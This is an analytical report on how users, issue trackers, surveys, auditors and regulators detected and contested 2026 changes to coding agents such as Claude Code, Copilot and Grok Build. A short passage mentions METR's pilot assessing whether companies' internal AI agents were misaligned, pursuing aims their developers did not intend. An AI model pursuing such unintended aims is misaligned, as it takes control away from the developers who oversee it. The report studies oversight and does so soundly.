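Most of the quick responses followed evidence that anyone could check, such as a sentence to search for or a function to read. The changes were also easy to undo. SpaceXAI stopped the uploads with a single server-side flag. GitHub began withdrawing Copilot's tips within hours of the story spreading on a Monday morning, according to TechSpot (2026). Windows Central (2026) reported in an update that the tips were disabled by 10:45 AM Eastern time.

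The loss of quality took longer to resolve because the evidence was open to dispute, the faults were hard to reproduce and one of the fixes used more computing power.

But complaints can fail even with good evidence and a simple fix. azkore (2026), in *Claude Code Issue Tracker*, describes a bug that made the names users gave their sessions disappear from the list of past sessions. Claude Code saved each name in the session's file but searched for it only near the end, so after a few more turns of conversation it could no longer find the name. Users worked this out from the compiled program, proposed simple fixes and tested more than ten versions. They filed at least 12 reports about this and closely related bugs, starting on January 8. By March 14, no known Anthropic employee had replied to any of them.

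Claude wrote that analysis at azkore's request, and it covers only public activity, so Anthropic may have been working on the bug privately. An Anthropic engineer had also replied to a broader report with 45 votes, promising to raise the problems with the team. Still, the reports contained better technical evidence than many of the famous complaints but lacked publicity.

Publicity seemed to help in the dispute over file names. After the blog post about it reached Hacker News, Boris Cherny promised to fix the remaining problem with subagent output in the next release. He added, "I should have responded to the issue earlier, that's my miss." A good report can also succeed without much publicity. OpenAI fixed a regression in Codex the day after johnzfitch reported it, along with its cause and a way to reproduce it.

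### Single decisions or lasting procedures?

Anthropic had already promised to do better on quality before its problems in 2026. According to a status report quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one earlier fault affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had identified the causes by September 12. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that it was changing its internal processes.

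The three changes behind the 2026 complaints lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. The 2025 faults had been on the servers, and in 2026 Anthropic reported that it could immediately rule out the systems that run its models, perhaps because of its earlier work. It had no equally good check on the client and the system prompt, where the 2026 faults were.

Many of the procedures Anthropic promised in April 2026 address that gap. It said it would run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and would keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Instructions written for one model would apply only to that model. Any change that might make Claude less capable would get a trial period and a gradual release.

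These procedures would probably have caught the damage from the word limits, since broader tests eventually revealed it. They might not have prevented the lower reasoning effort, because Anthropic knew about that loss beforehand and accepted it. Having more staff use the public version might not have exposed the caching bug either, since it was mostly hidden in that version too. Anthropic's plan to give its code-review tool access to more of the related code is more promising, because Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had that access.

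Gradual releases limit the harm from a bad change, but they could make informal oversight harder because fewer people can confirm a complaint. If only a tenth of users receive a change, the others can't reproduce the problem, even with the same version installed. Such uneven exposure had already made the spring's complaints confusing.

Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic runs the tests it promised. They can see that it has used ClaudeDevs, its new account for explaining product decisions, and there are some signs of better disclosure. In its release notes for November 4, Anthropic warned that Claude could lose its earlier thinking when a user resumed a conversation begun on an older version. Users had learned of a similar loss in the spring from Claude's behaviour. On November 6, Anthropic added the setting that turns off server-side flags without turning off telemetry. Developers had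 complained that the two were linked, but Anthropic didn't say it was responding to them.

Anthropic's April promises were about quality and didn't cover secrecy, and the hidden marker was already in Claude Code when Anthropic made them. On June 10, Willison (2026) thought Fable 5's limits were the first silent interventions of their kind that Anthropic had announced. The marker was a different kind of secret, and Anthropic acknowledged it only after developers found it.

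The three Copilot defaults are better evidence that protest can change one decision without changing how a company makes the next one. Microsoft merged the co-author default 17 days after GitHub dropped the tips, and GitHub added Copilot as a default reviewer in July. The companies made and reversed all three changes within five months. The changes involved different products, and neither company seems to have announced a rule covering all three. A rule that Copilot adds nothing to shared work unless someone asks it to would have prevented them.

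SpaceXAI changed a procedure when it began asking users before keeping their data. But this was the same practice people had complained about, so the change is weak evidence of how the company will handle its next controversial feature.

### What happens to ordinary reports

Most reports never become news. Zhang and colleagues collected all the closed issues labelled as bugs on three agents' trackers, then removed duplicates, outdated reports and reports that didn't describe real defects.

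| Agent | All issues | Closed issues labelled as bugs | Bugs studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 |

Dividing closed bugs by all issues gives 24% for Claude Code, 49% for Codex and 8% for Gemini CLI. These are not success rates, because the totals include feature requests and other issues that aren't bugs, and each project uses labels differently. A closed report may also describe a fault that nobody fixed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted closed issues of every kind up to February 2026 and found that Gemini CLI had closed a slightly larger share than Codex, 81.8% compared with 77.8%.

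The study is more useful for showing what people report. Of the 3,864 bugs, 67% were functional failures, such as Codex displaying a change to a file without making it. Another 17.9% concerned usability or the interface, and only 1.7% concerned security. The researchers attributed 37.3% of the bugs to problems with configuration or connections to other software, and 10% to the model's own behaviour. They inferred these causes from the reports and discussions and didn't reproduce the bugs.

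The researchers suspect that the model's share is low partly because developers report failures that stop their work but tolerate or correct poor answers. The study also provides little evidence about disputes like those over hidden data or unwanted defaults. The researchers attributed only 12 bugs to mishandled sensitive data, and a complaint about a deliberate change might not have counted as a defect.

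Response times are also easy to misread. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that issues took a median of 10.8 days to resolve for Gemini CLI, 6.2 for Qwen Code and 0.8 for OpenCode, another open-source agent. But OpenCode's developers had closed only 54% of their issues, and the median leaves out the rest. The researchers suggest that the developers handle the easiest reports quickly and put off the others. Projects also close old issues in bulk. In December 2025, VS Code's maintainers and bots closed 5,951 issues, about a sixth of all closures in the 12 months studied.

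The researchers left out Claude Code because its source isn't public, but azkore looked at its tracker separately. About 82% of its issues had been closed by mid-March 2026, and bots closed an estimated 49% to 71% of those. The estimate relies on labels because checking who closed each issue would have taken too many requests to GitHub. The estimate also doesn't measure neglect, since closing a duplicate does no harm if the original report stays open.

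But the original report may close too. A week after the duplicate bot closes a report, another bot locks it, so users can't add comments. Someone who still has the problem needs to file a new report, which the duplicate bot may match to the locked one. This can scatter votes and evidence across many closed reports. Issues with at least ten thumbs-up are exempt from closure for inactivity, which favours complaints that already have support.

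Other issues get a warning after two weeks without activity and are closed two weeks later. In January 2025, the maintainers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, tried a similar policy with a much longer wait. They marked issues as inactive after two years, later shortened to 18 months, but still found that inactivity was "a poor stand-in for relevance" and that they had closed some reports they should have kept. Anthropic's bot used to close issues even when users had answered its warning. Anthropic changed this, according to a note in a copy of its repository on GitCode.

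### Limits of the comparison

The famous cases can't show how often complaints succeed, because they leave out complaints that got little publicity. Even the unsuccessful requests in the previous section were unusually popular. A fairer sample would start with changes instead of complaints. It could list every default altered in a year of release notes, then record which changes drew objections and which the company reversed. That would still miss changes the notes left out, such as the hidden marker.

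It's also hard to know what the companies would have done without the complaints. Anthropic said it was already planning to remove the marker. GitHub blamed its tips on a bug, which it might have fixed anyway, but probably not on the same day.

The discovery times are probably shorter than is typical for hidden changes, because they exclude changes that nobody found. If Anthropic had removed the marker in May, developers might never have looked for it. Someone could still have found it later in an old release, since those stay available for a while, but would have had less reason to search.

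Rerunning old releases, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did, is one way to find faults that users missed. They needed 3,500 runs and a model they controlled. Outsiders can't do the same with Claude Code, because Anthropic can change the model or the server-side flags between runs.

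## Whose concerns are heard

The developers who exposed Grok Build's uploads and Claude Code's hidden marker could record network traffic or read compiled code. Many people who use coding agents can't do either, and some aren't programmers. No one seems to have compared the two groups directly, but there is data on who uses the agents and separate research on who gives feedback about software.

### Who uses coding agents

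Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and inferred the user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary. Writing code didn't count as evidence of a programming job, so a lawyer who built a script to check contracts counted as a lawyer.

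The model inferred an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and related jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance. Management, sales and law were the fastest-growing occupations outside software. By a strict measure of success that required evidence such as passing tests, people in software jobs succeeded in 34% of sessions that produced code, and everyone else in 29%.

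Knowledge of the task made more difference than occupation. Users who seemed to be novices at the task met the strict measure in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures depend on a model's classification of the transcripts and exclude automated use, which is a substantial share of activity.

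Surveys cover professional developers, but their results differ even on how popular each agent is. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports usage of 66% for Claude Code and 59% for GitHub Copilot. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 39% and 21%. Stack Overflow apparently counted only people who use agents, while JetBrains counted all professional developers, but this explains little of the gap because 90% of JetBrains' respondents used agents at least weekly.

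Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports 30,903 responses, more than JetBrains' survey received, but Our World in Data warns that they aren't a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. JetBrains set quotas by region, offered its survey in eight languages and reweighted the answers. Its survey is probably the better guide, although JetBrains sells its own coding agents.

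### Who reports problems

*Voice of the Users* (Tizard, Rietz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,040 people about whether they wrote about software on app stores, product forums or social media. Men reported doing so more than women, and people between 35 and 45 more than other age groups. Linux users and people who spent more hours a day on their devices also reported writing more.

In a second survey, of 936 people, the researchers asked why users stayed silent when software disappointed them. The most common reasons were that they looked for an existing answer, found another app or expected a fix to take too long. None of these reasons means the user was satisfied. Many participants came from a pool of mostly students at a German university, so the exact pattern may differ among programmers.

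Women are a small minority on GitHub. *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022) reports that women made up 7.4% of all the developers whose gender the researchers could infer. But issues filed by women don't necessarily take longer to close. In the issue trackers of React, a web library, *Interact and React* (2025) found that women's issues closed after an average of 55 days, compared with 84 for men's, though this is only one project.

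Beta testers can differ from ordinary users more by country than by gender. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Standard Users* (2018) compared people who tested early versions of one product with its ordinary users. Men were a large majority of both groups, and their share was only slightly higher among the testers. But Iran had 16.2% of the ordinary users and 3% of the testers, and the United States had 10.1% of the users and 2% of the testers. Mexico, Indonesia and Brazil supplied the most testers, so volunteers do not always come from rich or English-speaking countries.

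A few people also do most of the writing in many online communities. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* found that the most active 1% of members wrote 73.6% of the posts and the least active 90% wrote 1.7%. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* found that 60% to 70% of registered members in two British communities for people with respiratory conditions never posted.

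People usually go to an issue tracker to report one specific fault, but they too are probably a small minority of users. Anthropic's sample of sessions alone included about 16 times as many people as there were issues in Zhang and colleagues' count of Claude Code's tracker up to December 2025, and some users had filed several issues. The comparison is rough because the tracker grew quickly in the following months. Voting brings in more people because a thumbs-up takes seconds, but voters still need a GitHub account and have to find the issue.

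### What people raise on VS Code's tracker

Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, studied VS Code's issue tracker from January 2021 to June 9, 2026. They searched for 12 terms, including "Copilot", "Claude" and "AI-generated", and found 43,806 candidate issues. Many had little to do with AI, because they matched on words such as "Cursor", which is the name of a coding tool but also appears in complaints about the mouse pointer.

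The researchers labelled 300 issues by hand and used them to train a classifier to remove irrelevant ones. The classifier kept 25,227 issues. In tests, 79% of the issues it kept were relevant, and it kept 84% of all the relevant issues.

They also used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar meanings, to sort nearly all the candidates into 125 topics. The largest coherent topics about AI included agents reading and editing files, session management, and agents failing to run. The topic on quotas and billing contained 590 issues, and the one on sign-in problems contained 492. Some topics were useless, including two of the 25 largest, which consisted mainly of standard messages from the bots that sort issues.

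To look at broader themes, the researchers used the 169 hand-labelled issues that had passed the filter. The counts below come from applying the published percentages to that sample.

| Theme | Share | Issues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixing | 49.1% | 83 |
| Productivity and workflow | 20.7% | 35 |
| Security | 8.9% | 15 |
| Testing | 3.0% | 5 |
| Hallucination | 2.4% | 4 |
| Code generation | 1.2% | 2 |
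| Documentation | 1.2% | 2 |
| Licensing | 0.6% | 1 |
| Other | 13.0% | 22 |

Hallucination (a model inventing things) and licensing seem to be uncommon subjects, but the sample is too small to say how uncommon. One licensing issue in a sample of 169 could mean anywhere from a handful to about 800 in the whole set. A single person assigned the labels, with help from an AI model. The categories are also less clear than they look. The researchers classed sign-in problems as security, and they could easily have put a report that Copilot had invented a function under bug fixing.

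Complaints about VS Code's false co-author lines fell within the study's dates but aren't noticeable in the results. Some may be in a source control topic that the researchers set aside as ordinary editor business. The study's issue counts also give a billing error that affects one customer the same weight as a default that affects millions.

Developers gave different answers when asked about their worries directly. Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other workers in late April for *Agents on a leash* (2026). Accuracy and security were their main concerns about agents, with 47% strongly agreeing that accuracy was a barrier to using them and 44% that security was. Only 38% agreed at all that cost was a barrier, though billing was one of the larger AI topics on VS Code's tracker.

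The survey counted people and the tracker study counted reports, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. A survey that lists accuracy as a possible concern also encourages people to say they worry about it. Even so, many developers can worry about something they rarely report.

The most likely explanation is that people use a tracker for problems its owners can fix. Microsoft's engineers can repair a broken sign-in page, but they can do much less about a false answer that a model gave once and may never repeat, and they can't settle a general worry about licensing by changing the code. Superbloom's *Feedback and Knowing your Users*, which discusses software for researchers, similarly describes communication channels as structured around what developers do.

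Rumriankit and colleagues conclude that surveys and issue trackers show different parts of developers' experience, and that neither should replace the other. Tracker issues still give some evidence of priorities, since a developer who can't sign in to a paid tool presumably cares about that a great deal. But a company that ranked its users' concerns by counting issues would probably give too little weight to accuracy.

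### The users who stayed on medium effort

Usage data can also be a poor guide to what users want. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium in March 2026, it made the setting more visible by adding a notice at startup and an effort selector, and by bringing back "ultrathink", a word that users could type to request more thinking. Even so, Anthropic reported, "most users retained the medium effort default". It restored the higher default anyway, because users had said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

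Many of the users who stayed on medium may have been content, since it was faster and made their usage limits last longer. Someone who mainly asks for small edits might reasonably prefer medium.

Others may have meant to change the setting but never did. People often keep defaults they wouldn't have chosen, especially when they aren't sure switching would help.

Some users didn't know the default had changed, like the one who learned of it only when the output got worse. Novices could have seen the notice and still not connected "effort" with a bad edit two days later. This explanation has more direct evidence than inertia does, but only from a few comments by people who eventually found out.

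Anthropic's statement is compatible with any mixture of the three. It gave no figure, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. People who had cancelled their subscriptions would no longer be counted. Someone who kept the default setting but typed "ultrathink" before every difficult task might have counted as staying on medium.

The best evidence would be what users did after April 7. Many should have gone back to medium once the default was high if most preferred it, whereas most would have stayed on high if they simply kept whatever Anthropic chose. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published this data. Even with it, it would be hard to tell users who knew their setting and left it alone from users who didn't know it, without asking them which setting they were on. Anthropic could also have made users choose a level when they first opened the new version, with a short explanation of the costs, though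 some would have clicked through without reading it.

Without this evidence, it's hard to tell whom the complaints represented. If the silent users didn't know about the setting, the people who complained got them a better product. If the silent users were content, Anthropic made their sessions slower and used up their limits faster to satisfy a vocal minority.

### People with little voice

Novices are the clearest example of users who leave without reporting problems, since they often abandon troubled sessions. A beginner may not know whether the agent caused a failure, and an accountant using Claude Code may never have heard of GitHub. The private feedback command is easier to use, but the public can't see the reports these users send through it.

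Research can also leave out novices. Zhang and colleagues excluded reports caused by "user misuse or configuration errors" from their collection of bugs. That makes sense in a study of software defects, but if many beginners misuse a feature in the same way, the design may be at fault.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people report problems with coding agents in languages other than English. *Along the Margins* (2023) summarises earlier research showing cultural differences in how people give feedback, and reports no known study of how marginalised communities give feedback about software. Language may now be less of an obstacle to filing a bug report, because an agent can translate it, but it still makes it harder to follow an argument on Hacker News. Few English-speaking users are likely to have seen suwa_nobu's careful test of Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md, which was written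 in Japanese.

Users in China have another reason to keep quiet. Anthropic doesn't permit the use of Claude Code there, so anyone who complains under a traceable name is admitting to breaking its rules. Users in China were also the most likely to have Claude Code's hidden marker in their requests.

Employees often can't choose their agent or publish transcripts that contain their employer's code. About 30% of the Stack Overflow respondents who gave their organisation's size worked somewhere with at least 1,000 employees. Large employers have a strong voice of their own, as Tobi Lütke showed when he threatened to ban Claude Code at Shopify, but they don't always want what their staff want. Developers worry about commits that credit AI, but a manager may welcome them. In April, 75% of the executives who responded to Stack Overflow disagreed that cost was a barrier to using agents, though it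 may be one for a freelancer who pays for a subscription.

Maintainers of open-source projects have to deal with agents that other people chose. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines 54,713 code review comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left in 341 repositories, and notes that developers don't always find such feedback useful. Maintainers can complain on GitHub's forum, but GitHub can ignore them, as it did with the two most popular requests there in 2025.

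The people who rely on the finished software have the least say. Someone using a hospital's booking system can't tell whether an agent wrote part of it, let alone whether the agent's maker had lowered its reasoning effort that month, so they will complain to the hospital if the system fails.

### When experts protect everyone else

This would matter little if expert users reliably found the faults that affect everybody, and there is a good case that they often do. An expert is more likely than a novice to notice that an agent's edit is wrong. One sign Anthropic used to rate users' expertise was whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them.

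Experts can also notice problems that averages hide. Anthropic found that success rates rose over the seven months it studied, both for people in software jobs and for others, even though those months included the whole period of the medium default and most of the caching bug. Newer models or easier tasks may have outweighed the damage, and weekly figures might show a dip. But the long-term trend alone would have given no reason to investigate, while heavy users like Ben Vanik were already collecting evidence.

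The argument works best for privacy. cereblab was not a typical Grok Build user, but that made no difference because hardly anyone wants a company to take an undisclosed copy of their passwords. SpaceXAI stopped the uploads for everyone with one flag. Similarly, Thereallo helped expose Claude Code's marker even though the client would not have marked Thereallo's own requests.

Even when the problem is privacy, other users benefit automatically only if the company fixes it for everyone. The opt-out from Copilot training and the advice to replace passwords after Grok Build's uploads protected only the people who heard about them and acted on them.

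The argument is weaker for defaults, because users want different things. The technology officer who missed Claude Code's file names and the developer who preferred the shorter display were both experienced, and each could say accurately what suited them, but not what a beginner would find easiest to follow. If the default reasoning effort is raised, a developer whose employer pays for unlimited use loses little, but a student on a cheap plan may run out of usage before finishing an assignment.

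VS Code's co-author line divided people in another way. Developers rightly complained about false credits, and Microsoft fixed the bug that caused them. Microsoft also turned the feature off by default, so accurate labels now appear only when the person writing the code asks for them. That suits many authors, but it's less helpful to maintainers who want to know which changes need a closer look, or to people who want to avoid software written with AI and have never seen a commit message.

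## How user scrutiny compares with formal audits

A formal audit doesn't depend on who notices a problem or has time to complain. An auditor could check for problems affecting the beginners, employees and non-English speakers whose concerns rarely reach an issue tracker, and could examine servers and internal records that users never see. So far, though, formal assessments of coding agents and their makers have mostly addressed other questions. A formal document brought the change to light in only one of the eight disputes, and the company had written that document itself.

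### What the formal checks examine

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes it after testing the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether its systems handle data completely and accurately). The auditor might check that a second engineer approves each code change, or that people who leave the company lose their access. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests whether they worked over several months.

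ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how companies manage AI. To be certified, a company has to show an outside body that it has procedures for assessing AI risks, assigning responsibility and correcting problems. Like a SOC 2 audit, certification mainly examines how the company works. Neither would normally reveal that a new version of an agent does something the previous version didn't.

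Independent evaluators usually concentrate on models. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies were misaligned, meaning they might pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, which customers don't normally see. A system card covers some of the same topics, but the company that developed the model writes it and decides what to include.

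Regulators have legal powers that these assessors lack. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a national authority can demand information, order a company to stop using personal data and impose fines. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for X, opened an inquiry after reports that people were using Grok to make sexualised images. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built data protection into its product and assessed the risks beforehand. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* puts the maximum fine at 4% of a company's global revenue.

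The GDPR covers only personal data. Most source code isn't personal data, but a repository's history usually contains its contributors' names and email addresses, so Grok Build's uploads probably included some.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents about general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, require changes and fine providers. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, by which time the companies had responded in seven of the eight disputes. The powers cover models, so a complaint about an agent's display or its product tips would probably fall outside them.

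### What makers of agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what companies had published by December 31, 2025 about 30 agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent, eight of them about safety, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). The makers of 25 of the agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

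The researchers found documented third-party testing for only three products: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. But 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers are therefore much more likely to learn that an outsider has checked a company's procedures than that an outsider has tested its agent.

The coding agents did well by comparison. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and Claude Code and Codex were two of the four products with their own system cards. OpenAI and Google had also published the client code for Codex and Gemini CLI, while 23 of the 30 agents were fully closed.

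Three of the eight disputes in 2026 were nevertheless about Claude Code. A popular agent has more people watching it, so this doesn't mean that disclosure makes a company behave worse. But the Index measures how much a company publishes, not whether the product does what users expect. The researchers didn't test the agents, and they received substantive comments from the makers of only four. They also left out GitHub Copilot because they excluded coding-only tools.

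The Index went out of date quickly in at least one respect. It counted ten agents that showed detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Within ten weeks of the cutoff date, Anthropic had removed file names and the text of the model's thinking from Claude Code's normal display.

### Users and appointed assessors

| | Users and outside developers | SOC 2 and ISO auditors | Independent evaluators | Data protection authorities |
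| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Their own machines, network traffic and any public code | Company records and staff | Whatever the company agrees to | Can demand information |
| Independence | No contract, but some work for rivals or sell related products | The company usually pays | Varies | Public bodies |
| Standard of proof | None set, though others can often repeat the test | Stated criteria, often tested on samples | Expert judgement | Legal |
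| Coverage | Whatever bothers or interests them | Controls within the agreed scope | An agreed question, usually about models | Personal data |
| Frequency | Constant but uneven | Usually yearly | Occasional | Often after a complaint or press report |
| Publication | Usually immediate | SOC 2 reports are usually confidential | Public, sometimes with redactions | Often only after a long inquiry |
| Power to compel a remedy | None | None, but they can withhold a clean report or certificate | None | Orders and fines |

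Users have the least formal power, yet companies often gave in to them within days. Users could publish their findings immediately, and other people could check the evidence. For example, cereblab published the Grok Build captures and, as Arize notes, everything needed to repeat the test. An auditor's notes normally stay private, so readers have to trust the auditor's competence and honesty.

A regulator can also act quickly if a company cooperates. In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training AI on information X had gathered about other people through Grok Bot, an AI agent unrelated to Grok Build. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) relays a POLITICO report that X had suspended the practice. X presumably knew that the DPC could follow its request with an order.

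Legal power doesn't guarantee that a promise will last, though. After an earlier court case, X committed to stop training Grok on European users' public posts without valid consent, and the DPC ended its investigation. The Decoder reports that the DPC later opened another investigation into whether X was doing this. A regulator can at least demand records, while users who doubt a promise about what happens on a company's servers can do little except complain again.

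Regulators also depend on outsiders to alert them to problems. When the DPC announced its inquiry into Grok's images, its deputy commissioner said the DPC had been in contact with X since the first media reports several weeks earlier. A developer who publishes a finding may therefore prompt a formal inquiry as well as a protest, though the Grok Build captures do not seem to have led to an inquiry.

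### Would an audit have caught these changes?

The second column of this table is inferred from what each check normally covers. None of the companies has published an audit result that directly addresses the change users objected to.

| Dispute | Closest formal check | Was it in force? | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's hidden file names | None | No | None |
| Claude Code's loss of quality | Independent evaluation | Yes, but on a different question | No public finding about the loss |
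| Copilot's tips, co-author line and reviewer default | SOC 2 tests of how a company approves changes | Unclear for these products | None public |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | System card | Yes | Anthropic disclosed the limits |
| Claude Code's hidden marker | Data protection law | Yes, for users in the EU | No known finding |
| Grok Build's uploads | Data protection law, or a SOC 2 report covering confidentiality | The law was; a report is unclear | No known finding |

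The loss of quality is the clearest example of assessors having access but studying something else. METR's pilot ran from February 16 to March 16, so it was under way when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort and began to hide its thinking. But METR was studying agents that the companies used themselves, so it had no particular reason to compare customers' settings from week to week. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators risk "false assurance from model-only documentation", and all three causes Anthropic named were in the product around the model.

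An auditor could even have approved the process that led to a bad change. SOC 2 auditors typically test a company's change controls by looking for evidence that somebody reviewed the changes. One Microsoft employee proposed that VS Code credit Copilot as a co-author by default, and another merged the change. That might well have satisfied an auditor, who would have had no reason to ask whether Copilot deserved the credit.

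People learned from Fable 5's system card about a limit they would have struggled to find by themselves, because Anthropic chose to disclose it. But the card gave readers no way to check how many requests the limit would affect, and Anthropic didn't disclose Claude Code's marker in the same way.

Grok Build is the hardest case for the formal checks because the fault concerned confidential data, which is supposed to be their strong point. The Next Web reports that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. An assessor could have tested that claim in an afternoon with a proxy. But a SOC 2 auditor usually starts from the company's own description of its systems and might not have looked for an upload that the description omitted. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether one covered Grok Build, let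 alone what the auditor tested.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's later work at Anthropic is a better test of what a formal assessment can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, benchmark scores and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

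METR estimated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, which customers could not have done by comparing transcripts, however many took part. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could see the conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that these details could help competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and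 couldn't discuss.

The published benchmark estimate leaves a lot of room for disagreement. METR's main calculation put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR also had other evidence, but outsiders have to trust its reading of it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

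Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR said in its spring report on four companies that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been held back. The question about research speed probably required evidence that was more commercially sensitive.

Access was valuable even with the redactions because METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the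 July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, writing of the company's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Among other problems, it thought the survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to work there can evidently still publish unwelcome findings, although the company decides whether to invite it back.

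Anthropic gave METR more access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that METR staff were receiving "employee-like access". It also said evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo has six people working there for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can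 establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

Auditors face significant restrictions compared with a developer who can capture traffic on a personal laptop and post it the same evening. They also get far better access, including to unreleased models and training data. But the first assessments concern models during training and internal use, and none of the four claims Apollo is testing is about what Codex sends from a customer's machine, so someone worried about that would still need a proxy to inspect the traffic.

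### The allegations against Delve

Compliance attestations can fail more completely if nobody did the audit properly. *Delve* (DeepDelver, March 2026) accused the company Delve, which helps startups obtain SOC 2 reports, of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver also alleged that firms advertised as US auditors were Indian "certification mills" that approved whatever they received.

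DeepDelver, a group of anonymous former customers of Delve, compared notes and obtained a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group found that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. Delve disputes the allegations and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

That explanation is plausible for some of the repeated text, since auditors reuse a lot of wording. It wouldn't excuse the more serious allegation, that conclusions were written before an auditor had examined the evidence. Lovable, which makes an AI coding product, was among the clients that announced a move to a competitor. If the allegations are true, Lovable's customers may have relied on a report that provided no evidence about its security, though this doesn't show that its security was poor.

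Delve's customers exposed the alleged fraud much as users exposed changes to coding agents. Each customer had seen only its own report, and the repetition became obvious when customers compared them. The buyers who received those reports were less able to spot the problem, because a single report can look convincing on its own.

### Proposals for deeper audits

In the 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors with black-box access, who can only give a model inputs and study its outputs, can miss serious failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. The researchers wanted auditors to be able to examine a model's internal workings, along with its code, documentation and training data.

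Users of coding agents have black-box access to the model but can often inspect the client. Their strongest evidence has concerned behavior caused by the client, such as Claude Code's marker and Grok Build's uploads. Ben Vanik had thousands of transcripts but couldn't separate the effects of a new model from those of a new thinking setting. Someone with Anthropic's internal records might have been able to.

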